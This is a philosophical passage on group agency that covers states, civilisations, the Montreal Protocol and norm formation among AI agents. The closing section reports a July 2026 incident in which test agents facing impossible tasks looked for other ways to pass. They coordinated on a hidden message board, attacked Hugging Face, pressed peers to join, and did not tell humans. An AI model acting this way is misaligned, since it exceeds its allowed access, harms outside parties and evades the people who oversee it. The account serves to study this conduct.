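The United States, considered as a whole with its people among its parts, also has much of the organisation that materialists usually look for. Its parts exchange enormous amounts of information. It defends itself when attacked, monitors its own condition and issues statements about itself to other countries. Schwitzgebel asks what a rabbit has that the United States lacks, and finds no answer that a materialist could give without also excluding the aliens.

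One reply is that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. This would mean the United States isn't conscious, but the principle needs independent justification. Ned Block imagined a woman whose body gradually takes in matter made of tiny crewed spaceships that behave exactly like ordinary particles. It seems odd that she should lose consciousness because her particles have crews. François Kammerer has proposed a narrower rule, which denies consciousness to a whole roughly when it is organised as it is only because its conscious parts have thoughts about it. This rule excludes countries but not the woman in Block's example.

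List offered a different reply in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018). He drew on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's information belongs to the whole and not to its parts taken separately. Because a brain is highly integrated and a group of people much less so, he tentatively concluded that group agents lack consciousness. This rests on the theory, which is controversial. Others may instead treat the conclusion of Schwitzgebel's argument as a reason to doubt materialism. None of these replies is decisive, but they show that Schwitzgebel's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that complicated, intelligent-looking organisation is enough for consciousness.

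A group may not need consciousness to be an agent. List's conditions for agency don't mention it, and List notes that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting them. John Searle would object that a state counts as a belief only if it could in principle become conscious. By that standard, the association's judgement about silt is at best a stand-in for a belief, since Clara can be conscious of it but the association can't. Someone who accepts Searle's view should deny that groups, and most robots, are agents in the full sense. The association would still record how things are and adjust its plans accordingly, which is what List means by agency.

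Consciousness seems to matter more for what anyone owes to a group. *Zombies Incorporated* redevelops an old objection to theories of corporate agency that would make corporations moral patients, beings that matter morally for their own sake. Standard agents are owed a certain kind of moral concern, which seems absurd to extend to a corporation. One can accept this and still hold that groups are agents, by arguing that an agent earns such concern by being able to suffer or enjoy its life, not simply by pursuing goals.

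### Legal rights

In most countries an association like the farmers' can own a barge, sue a builder and owe money in its own name. List and Pettit hold that group agents morally ought to have such legal rights and responsibilities, though their rights should be narrower than those of individuals.

Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, separates the question of whether groups are fit to bear legal rights and responsibilities from the question of whether it is valuable to grant them. On the first, Briggs thinks List and Pettit can draw support from the philosophy of mind, where many hold that mental states are real although nobody can analyse them in simpler terms. Briggs objects to their view on the second.

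Whether a group should be a legal person is a separate question from whether it is an agent. If the association can sign contracts, the builder doesn't need forty signatures, and his contract survives Bruno's resignation. Even a legislature that didn't believe in group agents could weigh these benefits to people against the harm done when members use the association to avoid paying their debts. Legal personality doesn't require agency either. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without anyone having to show that the river had beliefs.

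List argues, with some qualifications, that groups that can be held responsible need not have rights of their own. The association can owe the builder compensation without having a vote in local elections, which would only give some of the farmers a second say. If the farmers dissolve the association, they must settle its debts and divide its barge fairly, but they probably owe the association itself nothing unless it is conscious.

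## Whether states, civilisations and humanity act as agents

Humanity has more than eight billion members but, unlike the irrigation association, it has no membership list, no committee that meets and no minutes recording what it decided last year. People still say that humanity is wrecking its climate, or that it came to its senses over the ozone layer, and a few philosophers think such remarks could be literally true. States are an easier case because, although most citizens never applied to join, a state has offices whose holders decide things in its name.

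### States as artificial men

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes compared the state to an automaton, a machine such as a watch that moves by springs and wheels. He thought people make this "Artificiall Man" out of themselves, and that it can protect them because it is stronger than any real person. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) argues that Hobbes meant the comparison seriously but never claimed that the machine could think. Hobbes wrote just after the English Civil War. He believed people tended to be stupider in groups than alone, and he wanted a state that would keep working even with a fool in charge. On this reading, a state is an artificial agent that can do far more than any person but is no smarter than the people in it.

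Runciman also points out that a group can act without thinking together, or think together without acting. The slaves who hauled stone for the pyramids had enormous collective strength but no say in how it was used. Mathematicians who pool their ideas on a hard problem may never take any physical action together. An agent in List's sense has to both think and act, and most working states do. Statisticians count the population, diplomats report from abroad, and a cabinet can change the budget when the reports are bad. After an election, different people carry on the work of the same offices. A state can be an agent even if some taxpayers would rather not belong, because Pettit requires only that members go along with the arrangement knowingly, not freely. A country with two rival governments, each raising taxes and signing treaties, would not be an agent for as long as that lasted.

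In his 2004 article "The State as Person in International Theory", the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that states really do have intentions. Many other scholars of international relations treat the state's personhood as a convenient fiction. Wendt also asks whether states might be organisms or even conscious, but those claims are much harder to defend.

### What a civilisation is

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, asks whether civilisations could have virtues such as patience even though they have no cabinet to make decisions for them. To have virtues, they would need to be something like agents. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive social structure that coordinates people to a high degree across time and space and changes its environment in an organised way, for systematic reasons that persist over long periods.

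His examples of lasting institutions are China's imperial examinations and the Byzantine Empire's legal code. He also allows for change. The Meiji Restoration transformed Japanese society in the nineteenth century, but arguably the same civilisation continued, because it adapted its institutions while staying coherent enough to act.

Sandberg thinks civilisations also have different characters. Vikings settled where they happened to spend the winter, Greeks planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire grew mainly by absorbing and governing its neighbours. He suggests that these differences reflect how much weight each civilisation gave to future gains, how much risk it accepted and how it combined the efforts of individuals.

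The Greek example is evidence against his view. Corinth planned the colony at Syracuse, and other cities planned theirs, but nobody planned Greek colonisation as a whole. The cities look like separate agents that each followed a shared custom. A civilisation's character might often be just a set of norms that many separate agents keep. Sandberg's definition doesn't rule this out, since people can coordinate over centuries without a common aim.

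Sandberg doubts that a market can be virtuous on most accounts of collective virtue. Traders may make everyone richer without trying to, but none of them needs to reflect on whether the result is good. He thinks a civilisation can do better, because people's pooled understanding can shape what they do next. He says human civilisation became greener because scientists noticed certain dangers, activists and intellectuals publicised them, and governments and international bodies deliberated and responded with laws and treaties.

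That is a better candidate for collective thinking than a market. But most of the deliberating in this story took place inside organisations, such as governments, that can already make decisions. It remains to be shown that these separate deliberations formed a single one.

Membership is also a problem. Sandberg borrows Gilbert's idea of a plural subject, but says explicit agreement can't be necessary, because nobody can opt out of human civilisation. Gilbert still requires members to have openly expressed readiness for a joint commitment, and it is hard to see how someone who has never thought about human civilisation has done that.

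### Humanity as an adolescent

Sandberg takes the idea of civilisational virtue from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to human survival, Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose power is growing faster than its wisdom. He proposes looking at humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time" and asking whether it is prudent, patient or self-disciplined.

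Ord leaves open whether humanity's virtues have moral significance of their own or whether talk of them is just a useful way to spot weaknesses. The second view assumes very little. An economist, for example, can say that a country saves too little without assuming that the country thinks about its savings.

Humanity, if it includes everyone who has ever lived or will live, is an odd agent. An association can remain the same agent from 1950 to today because each committee inherits the previous one's minutes, debts and promises. Humanity has libraries and traditions, but no institution through which each generation takes up the previous one's decisions. Later generations can ignore earlier ones, and often don't know what they wanted.

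A civilisation can have a virtue that most of its members lack. Sandberg notes that a patient person plans for her own lifetime, but a patient civilisation must plan much further ahead. It might leave coal in the ground for people who will live in three hundred years, even if this left everyone now alive somewhat worse off. Institutions could secure this even if most citizens were impatient. Similarly, individual scientists can be biased and stubborn while peer review and repeated experiments gradually remove their mistakes. But a large group can differ from most of its members in these ways without pursuing any goal.

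### Whether anyone could steer history

Some historians and social theorists have thought that humanity couldn't be an agent because its course is fixed. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade held in 1872 that an individual man is a free agent, but the species is "the offspring of necessity". Sandberg explains the idea by comparing humanity to a gas. The molecules collide in ways too complicated to track, but the details average out, and pressure and temperature follow simple laws. If history works like this, people's choices average out too, and it makes no more sense to praise or blame humanity than to blame a gas for expanding.

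Sandberg replies that the details don't always average out. He draws on Karl Popper's argument that history depends on new ideas, which nobody can predict before someone has them. In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire and agreed to set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and to put the dollar at the centre of the world's currency system. According to Sandberg, the outcome depended heavily on who attended and on chance events there, and it affected economies everywhere. He compares such moments to an earthquake, which can begin when a single crystal grain slips.

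A critic could then make the opposite complaint, that if tiny events can redirect everything, history has too little order for anyone to attribute reasons to the whole. Sandberg answers that people build institutions to make one another's conduct more predictable. He cites the medieval Catholic Church as an institution that produced integrated action on the scale of a civilisation.

His replies refute the claim that general laws fix the course of history, but they don't show that a civilisation can choose. An earthquake can depend on one grain, but that doesn't make the earth's crust free. At Bretton Woods, officials exercised judgement, and the agents they acted for were mostly states. The medieval Church, with its pope, councils and courts, may well have been a group agent, but it was one powerful agent inside a civilisation that also contained kings who defied it.

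### Able but not obliged

Even if humanity is not an agent, people may want to say that it can halt climate change and that it ought to. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins accepts that it can but rejects the claim that it ought to.

Collins's case for group abilities starts from examples such as a path through a forest. Thousands of people may wear it into the ground over the years, though nobody planned it and none of them could have made it alone. It differs from a gap where no trees happened to grow because people's choices produced it. She proposes that an unorganised group can bring about an outcome if each member can do a part in some pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it.

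"Robustly" excludes flukes. Fifty philosophers at a conference could all happen to hit the bull's eye tonight, but they don't have the ability to do so. Even if each of them hit it nine times out of ten, all fifty would succeed on only about one evening in 200. By contrast, humanity, or at least everyone physically able, does have the ability to touch their noses at four o'clock next Tuesday. This sounds absurd only because nobody has a reason to do it. Collins says we would not question the ability if aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless we did it. She thinks this matters in politics, because it stops people from claiming that they can't do something they are just unwilling to do.

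Obligations are different, in her view, because only something that can make decisions can have one. She considers several ways in which humanity might seem to decide:

- **Everyone decides the same thing.** If each person on earth resolved to help halt climate change, there would be billions of decisions and no further one. Nor could a majority decide for the rest, because humanity has no rule that a majority counts.
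- **People persuade one another.** Members of an internet forum may argue until they all agree, but each still has the final say over her own decision.
- **People make conditional commitments.** Two drivers might each intend to turn left if the other does. Each one's turn then depends on both of them, yet they haven't made a decision as a pair.

Collins argues that obligations exist to guide decisions, so an obligation that no one could use to make a decision serves no purpose. If a voice from the sky commanded "halt climate change", no single listener could do it, and each would have to work out what she could contribute. Collins concludes that the obligations belong to individuals, although the size of the common problem helps determine what those obligations are.

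Some philosophers reply that people can hold an obligation jointly without forming an agent. Felix Pinkert, for instance, thinks people can have a joint obligation to do something as long as they are jointly able to do it. Collins allows that this may work for two people, who can each see what they have to do if "we must lift this". But she objects that halting climate change is so far beyond any one person's powers that people can't work out what to do from an obligation to halt it. This seems right for humanity, though it leaves unclear whether a crowd of fifty could hold a joint obligation.

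Collins does not, however, refute Ord. She adopts Rovane's standard, a commitment to rational unity, and assumes all theorists agree that humanity lacks such a commitment, but Ord and Sandberg don't obviously agree. Her forum and her drivers do show that they would have to produce a procedure that makes an answer humanity's own. Without one, anybody who says that humanity has decided something is only reporting how many individuals agree.

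### A world of separate states

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a related worry, more about danger than duty, in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He describes today's world order as semi-anarchic because governments can't reliably stop every small group within their borders from doing something terrible, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between governments. He fears that if someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city, nobody could respond on behalf of everyone.

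Bostrom's hypothetical alternative is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It might be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he added that a strong set of global norms would also count if it included effective means of its own enforcement. Sandberg remarks that a singleton might be very good at reducing risks and still be thoroughly vicious.

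Sandberg concludes that humanity has little autonomy at present. An autonomous agent controls what it does through rational reflection. Humanity's institutions allow some reflection, he says, but they have too little control over what people collectively do, because states remain largely free to act independently. Humanity still has far more autonomy than it did a few centuries ago, and he thinks it may slowly gain more as people discuss and coordinate globally. He suggests that AI might extend coordination enough to make humanity autonomous, provided AI became a real part of human reflection.

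He doesn't think this requires a singleton, since a person can be autonomous despite having conflicting impulses. But a person with conflicting impulses still ends up doing one thing, as Ana does when she can't decide whether to stay or leave. Governments that disagree about burning coal can act in opposite ways, with one closing its mines while another opens new ones. Humanity can act as an agent only if something brings them to a common course of action.

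### Law as a way of thinking together

The legal scholar Cyril Holm and Sandberg think that law already partly fills this role. Sandberg's seminar abstract *Serf's up* (2023) describes law as a "natural intelligence singleton", a system spread across a whole society that makes people's conduct regular enough for coordination to be rational. He insists that this is more than a metaphor. On his view, each society lives inside a system of collective extended cognition that solves problems too hard for individuals to solve alone.

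Extended cognition is the idea that thinking can take place partly outside anyone's head. Sandberg's 2025 paper cites Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on naval ships. Some crew members take bearings on landmarks, others record them, and someone plots them on a chart. Together they find a position that no single sailor could have worked out in time. Sandberg extends this idea to institutions, from queues to markets, in *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, the abstract of a later talk. He regards these institutions as tools that cultures have evolved to help people with limited minds cooperate.

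Law might work this way when a builder takes an order from the irrigation association. He has never met Ana and can't investigate her character, but contract law already settles what happens if the association fails to pay. Judges and legislators developed that law over centuries, and he can rely on it without knowing any of their reasons. Stockholm University's *Law, Singletons, and Leviathan*, a research project that includes Sandberg, applies the same idea to markets. Law protects each trader's freedom to work out what is best for himself, so that the calculations of millions of people can add up to an efficient economy. The project examines what would happen to that freedom if a machine could do these calculations better.

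In March 2025, Sandberg listed *Law, Liberty, Leviathan*, a full statement of the theory by Holm, himself and Fisher, as forthcoming from Stockholm University Press. The shorter statements make a good case that law saves people an enormous amount of thinking, but a weaker one that law itself thinks. When a rule about contracts stops working, a judge or a parliament has to notice and change it. Without them, law would be like the irrigation schedule that farmers kept to while half the crop died. Sandberg's doubts about markets therefore apply to law too.

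Law is also a singleton only in a loose sense. A worldwide legal order that enforced itself might meet Bostrom's description, but most law stops at a border, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. Law helps to create group agents within a country by determining who may sign for an association and whom its promises bind. Groups of countries have to rely on treaties for this, and a few treaties have done it well.

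### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica in 1985. On 16 September 1987, about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs and some related chemicals.

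No government had to act alone, because the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Enough had done so for the treaty to start on 1 January 1989. A government could therefore comply on the expectation that enough others would too, like someone who follows a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. But the treaty's rules were formal, and governments enforced them through their own laws.

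The parties first promised to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten extra years. As evidence of harm grew, the parties agreed in 1990 to end CFC use in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. They also set up a fund through which richer countries pay poorer ones to switch to other chemicals.

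The parties to the treaty monitored one another mainly through annual reports on how much of the controlled chemicals each had produced, imported and exported. They banned trade in these chemicals with non-members, which was a serious sanction, but were gentler with members. A committee of ten parties looked into breaches, and the parties could offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of a country's treaty privileges. Ostrom found that irrigation communities also started with mild penalties and moved to harsher ones. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline, the parties restricted its exports while other governments helped pay to close its factories. Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000.

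Independent scientists provided a check on the official figures. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again within a few years.

Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals they set out to control. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

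The parties came surprisingly close to meeting the conditions of agency:

| What an agent needs | What the parties had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of how things are | Yearly reports, and expert assessments at least every four years | Inspectors of their own who could enter factories |
| Goals | An agreed aim of eliminating the chemicals | Any aim outside this narrow field |
| The capacity to act | A common fund and a secretariat | The power to close a factory without its government |
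| Flexibility when circumstances change | A procedure for speeding up the cuts | The power to add new chemicals for a country that refuses to ratify |

The treaty's procedure for speeding up cuts is its most telling feature. A two-thirds majority, with further conditions about which countries are in it, can tighten the schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. The parties therefore have something like Pettit's plan for making plans. In principle they could adopt a decision that some of them reject, but in practice they have decided by consensus. A country can withdraw on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years, though none has.

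### Copenhagen

In December 2009, governments met in Copenhagen to try to agree on a successor to an existing climate treaty. More than a hundred heads of state or government came. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on the Copenhagen Accord, a short text that accepted the goal of keeping warming below two degrees and left each country to set its own target.

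Several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Tuvalu, objected when the text reached the full conference. The parties to the climate convention had never agreed on a rule for voting on such matters, so they needed consensus. Without it, the conference only "took note" of the accord. Later agreements included much of its content, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by roughly a fifth.

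This is close to Collins's picture of a group that cannot decide. The great majority of governments at the conference would have accepted the text, but the conference had not decided to accept it, because no rule made their support a decision of the conference.

A voting rule might not have saved the climate talks, though. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly everything people do with coal, oil and gas. If a majority had tried to force China or the United States to give up these fuels in 2009, that country might have left. The two cases differ both in their procedures and in how much countries had to give up to succeed, and two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered more.

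### An agent or a successful treaty

The ozone case shows that separate states can act together without a world government. It also shows which arrangements governments will accept and keep to for decades. Sandberg mentions the protocol as one sign that humanity might become an autonomous agent, but the same events fit a simpler explanation.

The US government estimated at the time that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and would cost it $21 billion. Even if the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would have gained well over $1 trillion, so unlike the farmer who is asked to repair the canal, it had no temptation to free ride. Small countries were tempted, since their own emissions hardly mattered, but the economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions made staying out worse than joining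 once enough others had joined. On this account, each government did what suited it, given what it expected the others to do, and the protocol was a well-designed equilibrium.

An observer could tell the two explanations apart only if they predicted different things. They would have done so if protecting the ozone layer had become a net loss for most individual governments, while remaining well worth it for all of them together, and trade bans had stopped working. A group agent with the goal of protecting the ozone layer would then have looked for another way to do it, whereas self-interested governments would have gradually stopped cooperating. These conditions never arose, and nobody can rerun 1987 with different costs. Even the parties' response to Russia fits both explanations, because a group agent would have helped a struggling member, and so would neighbours who wanted to protect themselves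 from its CFCs.

A group's failure to act together doesn't settle whether it is an agent, any more than a success does. The failure at Copenhagen doesn't prove that the parties to the climate convention were not an agent, since a committee can be an agent and still deadlock over a new gate. Researchers also tend to pick cases because they already know the outcomes, which makes the successes look more purposeful than they may have been.

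If the parties to the Montreal Protocol formed a group agent, its members were governments and it dealt with a short list of gases. A shepherd who had never heard of ozone benefited from what they did, and his government may have signed for him, but like most people alive in 1987, he took no part in the decision.

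## Norms and collective behaviour among AI agents

Researchers can run the same population of AI agents forty times and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a historical case like the Montreal negotiations. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps. Today it is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers studied norms among much simpler simulated agents before they turned to language models. In July 2026 they also got a record of AI agents that had organised themselves without being asked.

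### Silly rules

In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield published a model of groups that keep "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Members of these groups benefit from the important rules only if enough of the others will punish violations. They can't see in advance who would, so they have to judge from how others respond to the violations they witness.

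Suppose that neighbours punish 90 per cent of violations in a well-run village and 50 per cent in a lax one. A newcomer who has no idea which kind she has joined should be 64 per cent confident that it is well run after seeing one violation punished, and 95 per cent confident after seeing five punished in a row. If the only rule is against stealing water, and someone steals once a year, seeing five violations takes her five years. If the village also has a dress code that somebody breaks every month, it takes less than half a year. The dress code also helps her find out sooner if people have stopped enforcing rules. In the model, silly rules like this one made groups more robust and more adaptable when something shook people's confidence in enforcement.

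This works only if silly rules require little sacrifice and the people who enforce them would also enforce the important ones. The villagers who burn 20 units of grain every midsummer give up a lot for the information.

In 2022, Raphael Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield and others ran a simulation in which agents that learned by trial and error gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. The researchers also tested making the berry taboo by rewarding agents for punishing any other agent that ate it. The agents then learned to avoid the berry more easily, because the punishment came sooner than the poison's effects.

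Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the agents' overall results, mainly in the middle stages of learning. There were more violations with two taboos, so the agents had more practice at punishing. Tests of individual agents showed that they learned to comply only after others had learned to enforce.

An agent has normative competence if it can detect sanctions, link them to the conduct that prompted them, and adjust its own conduct. Köster's agents acquired a simple form of this. But the researchers had chosen the taboos and rewarded the agents for enforcing them, so the experiment shows how agents can learn to follow a norm but doesn't show where norms come from.

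### Language models agree on a name

Language models can arrive at a convention that nobody chose for them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had them play the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had run with people. The standard population was 24 copies of one model. In each meeting, two copies each picked a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy received the rules and a record of its last five meetings, but was not told that it was part of a population.

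With ten equally popular letters, two copies would match by chance one time in ten. For three of the four models, every copy in a population was using the same letter by about round 15. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed, as did populations that could choose from the whole alphabet.

These are conventions in roughly the same sense as the human players' names, and they fall short of Lewis's strict definition for the same reason. They are not social norms, because nothing in the game led a copy to expect disapproval for using the wrong letter. The experimenters also asked each model to predict a player's next move and counted its answer as that move, so it slightly overstates the result to say that the model itself was trying to coordinate.

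### A bias that no single agent has

All ten letters were equally good, yet some won much more often than others, partly because some models preferred certain letters from the start. For instance, when given the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the populations. But favourites also emerged in populations whose members had no initial preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced one case in detail, using the model Llama 3.1 and only two letters, Q and M. In its first meeting, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from a fair coin. In its second, it nearly always kept a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed, so the two letters were still level. The bias appeared in the third meeting, mainly among agents that had failed twice:

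| Letters the agent had played, both without success | Chance of Q next | Chance of M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q, then M | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| M, then Q | 15.2% | 84.8% |

Agents went back to their first letter far more often when it was M than when it was Q. If the model treated the letters alike, the two rows would show the same rate of return. Over the most likely histories, this bias raised the share choosing M to 56.3 per cent. Agents met M more often in later games and kept it when it worked, so M's advantage grew.

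A safety test that examined one agent at a time, with no history, would have found no bias. The population's bias doesn't match the initial preferences of any member, though anyone who knew how the model responds to every possible history could have predicted it. The bias supervenes on the members' dispositions, as a committee's judgement does on its members' views.

The share of dissenters needed to overturn a convention also depended on the model and the letter. Among people playing this game, the threshold was about a quarter. Among the language models, it ranged from 2 per cent, or about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent. A population was harder to move away from its favourite letter than towards it. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the less favoured letter as their convention switched without any dissenters, even though the payoffs made both letters equally good conventions.

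### Later tests

Ashery, now publishing as Ariel Flint, soon extended this work with the same two co-authors and a fourth researcher. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these records to simulate much larger populations. This time the words were socially loaded. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two. In another case, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay".

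Larger populations were more predictable. When copies of GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of runs at the four population sizes shown, from smallest to largest. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small population, but chance averages out as the population grows, so the model's tendencies determine the outcome. The size at which the result became certain varied from two agents to about 10,000.

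*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether such agreement reflects collective reasoning, systematic bias or chance. It describes 24 copies of GPT-4o that agreed on one of three labels, although there was no right answer and no reward for agreeing. It finds that chance matters less in larger populations, which is consistent with Flint's finding. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the choice probabilities that Flint's team extracted, so this follow-up is not an independent check.

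A separate team tried a simpler game on three small models. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, gave each agent a list of words. When a partner proposed a word, the model answered yes or no. After a yes, both agents kept that word and dropped all their others. Let π be the chance that a listener says yes to a word already on its list, and φ the chance that it says yes to a word that isn't. De Nobili and her or his colleagues derived that one of two rival words will tend to win if

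3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

A perfect listener has π = 1 and φ = 0, which gives 2. The Llama model on its most random setting had a π of about 0.55 and an early φ of about 0.5, which gives −0.35. Its populations did take a long time to settle, and they began settling as φ fell.

According to the paper's abstract, the agents always reached consensus, but copies of one model on its least random setting had not done so after 175,000 meetings. The test also provides less evidence about language models than the original did, because the researchers' program deleted the rival words. De Nobili and colleagues mention another study, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in which agents could agree on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size. It seems well established that language models can form conventions, but whether a given population will do so depends on the model, the task and the number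 of agents.

Few of these experiments involve sanctions. In a 2024 study that did, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami let language models talk to one another in a version of Axelrod's game, and reported that the agents developed norms about enforcing norms. The models' training data presumably included many descriptions of people doing the same, so it is hard to tell whether these norms arose from the game.

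### A website for agents

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents or people started a behaviour. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is therefore poor evidence that agents form norms on their own. Agents there posted about consciousness and coding, voted on one another's posts and produced a religion called Crustafarianism, with its own prophets and scriptures. In an opinion piece, *The Mores of Machines*, Dias (2026) calls the result a culture that nobody designed. But people had set up the agents and told them to post, sometimes perhaps with detailed instructions, and scammers later overran the site. Most of the agents were also copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

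### The message board of July 2026

The records from July 2026 are much better. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they looked for another way to pass. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Below, words such as "promised" describe what the agents wrote and did, not what they felt.

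The board began with a request for help. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. They soon had standard ways to sign a message, address another agent and mark a question or an answer. Some conventions needed more than one attempt. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, created its own because the main list had become too crowded. It told others how to leave messages in it, and within a day the practice had spread.

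The agents also had rules for sharing things. An agent could be the "owner" of a piece of work, and others could post a "hold" or a "veto". In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file vanished. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, since only the owner was supposed to. The teammate looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when no one objected. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and left the new file alone.

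These rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Others ignored holds, and the agents whose work they overwrote complained angrily. Yet one agent decided to keep a hold even after noting that many others were breaking it. This goes beyond Bicchieri's definition, under which someone who follows a social norm would normally stop once she no longer expected others to follow it. The complaints also suggest that some agents treated a hold as something others *ought* to respect, so a few of the board's conventions had probably become norms.

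### Coordinators, recruits and refusals

The board's founder was running out of computing budget when another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and findings, and the newcomer became the board's most active coordinator. While it was active, it handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and many of the agents that accepted them passed parts of the work to others. Other agents led most of the attack on Hugging Face.

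The coordinator made some agents recruiters. They looked for agents near the end of their budgets and urged them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but might teach the others something. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" and promised to take part, then asked for a delay. When another agent told it to honour its commitment, it wrote that it would, but METR could not confirm that it did. This closely resembles what Gilbert's walkers owe each other, because the agent had given its word and treated the demand to keep it as a reason to do so.

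Agents also appealed to the board when they were unsure what was allowed. One wanted to email a stranger to ask for access to some data. It asked the board for consent or a veto, another agent vetoed the email as improper, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents that noticed something alarming reported it to the board, which METR says they considered a "reasonable authority". METR's search found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about the others' behaviour, and none did.

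Once the attack was under way, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for a few hours joined in. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another carried on but would not touch anything that might shut down Hugging Face's machines. Many that joined had written that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

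The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. An agent's written reasoning may also not reflect what caused it to act. The messages agents sent, and the fact that other agents answered and acted on them, are firmer evidence.

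### Whether the board was an agent

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, reads these events as the birth of a social order at a higher level than the agents. He distinguishes the message board, a place to store text, from "the Board", which the agents created by using it. He gives four reasons to treat the Board as a social entity:

- Nobody designed it.
- Its conventions and projects outlasted particular agents.
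- It was one order with distinct roles inside it.
- Agents treated what came from it as a reason to act.

Grinbaum calls the process self-transcendence, meaning that agents together produce an order that then acts on each of them as if from outside. The title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred fallen angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a plan together. The July agents swore no such oath, but Grinbaum thinks people will be tempted to describe a gradual process as if it had a founding moment, and he notes how quickly journalists began to write about a "hive mind".

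Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, offers a more modest term, "artificial social fact", for a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among AI agents, can't be reduced to the behaviour of any one of them, and then shapes what others do. Bülbül says such patterns don't show that AI agents form societies in the human sense. The mailboxes fit this description well, because an agent that arrived on 11 July found them already in use and had a good reason to open one.

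Grinbaum's four features would also fit a language, or the irrigation farmers' rule about turns. He compares the Board to queues and markets, and accepts that it doesn't meet all the conditions of corporate agency. Its membership kept changing, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions.

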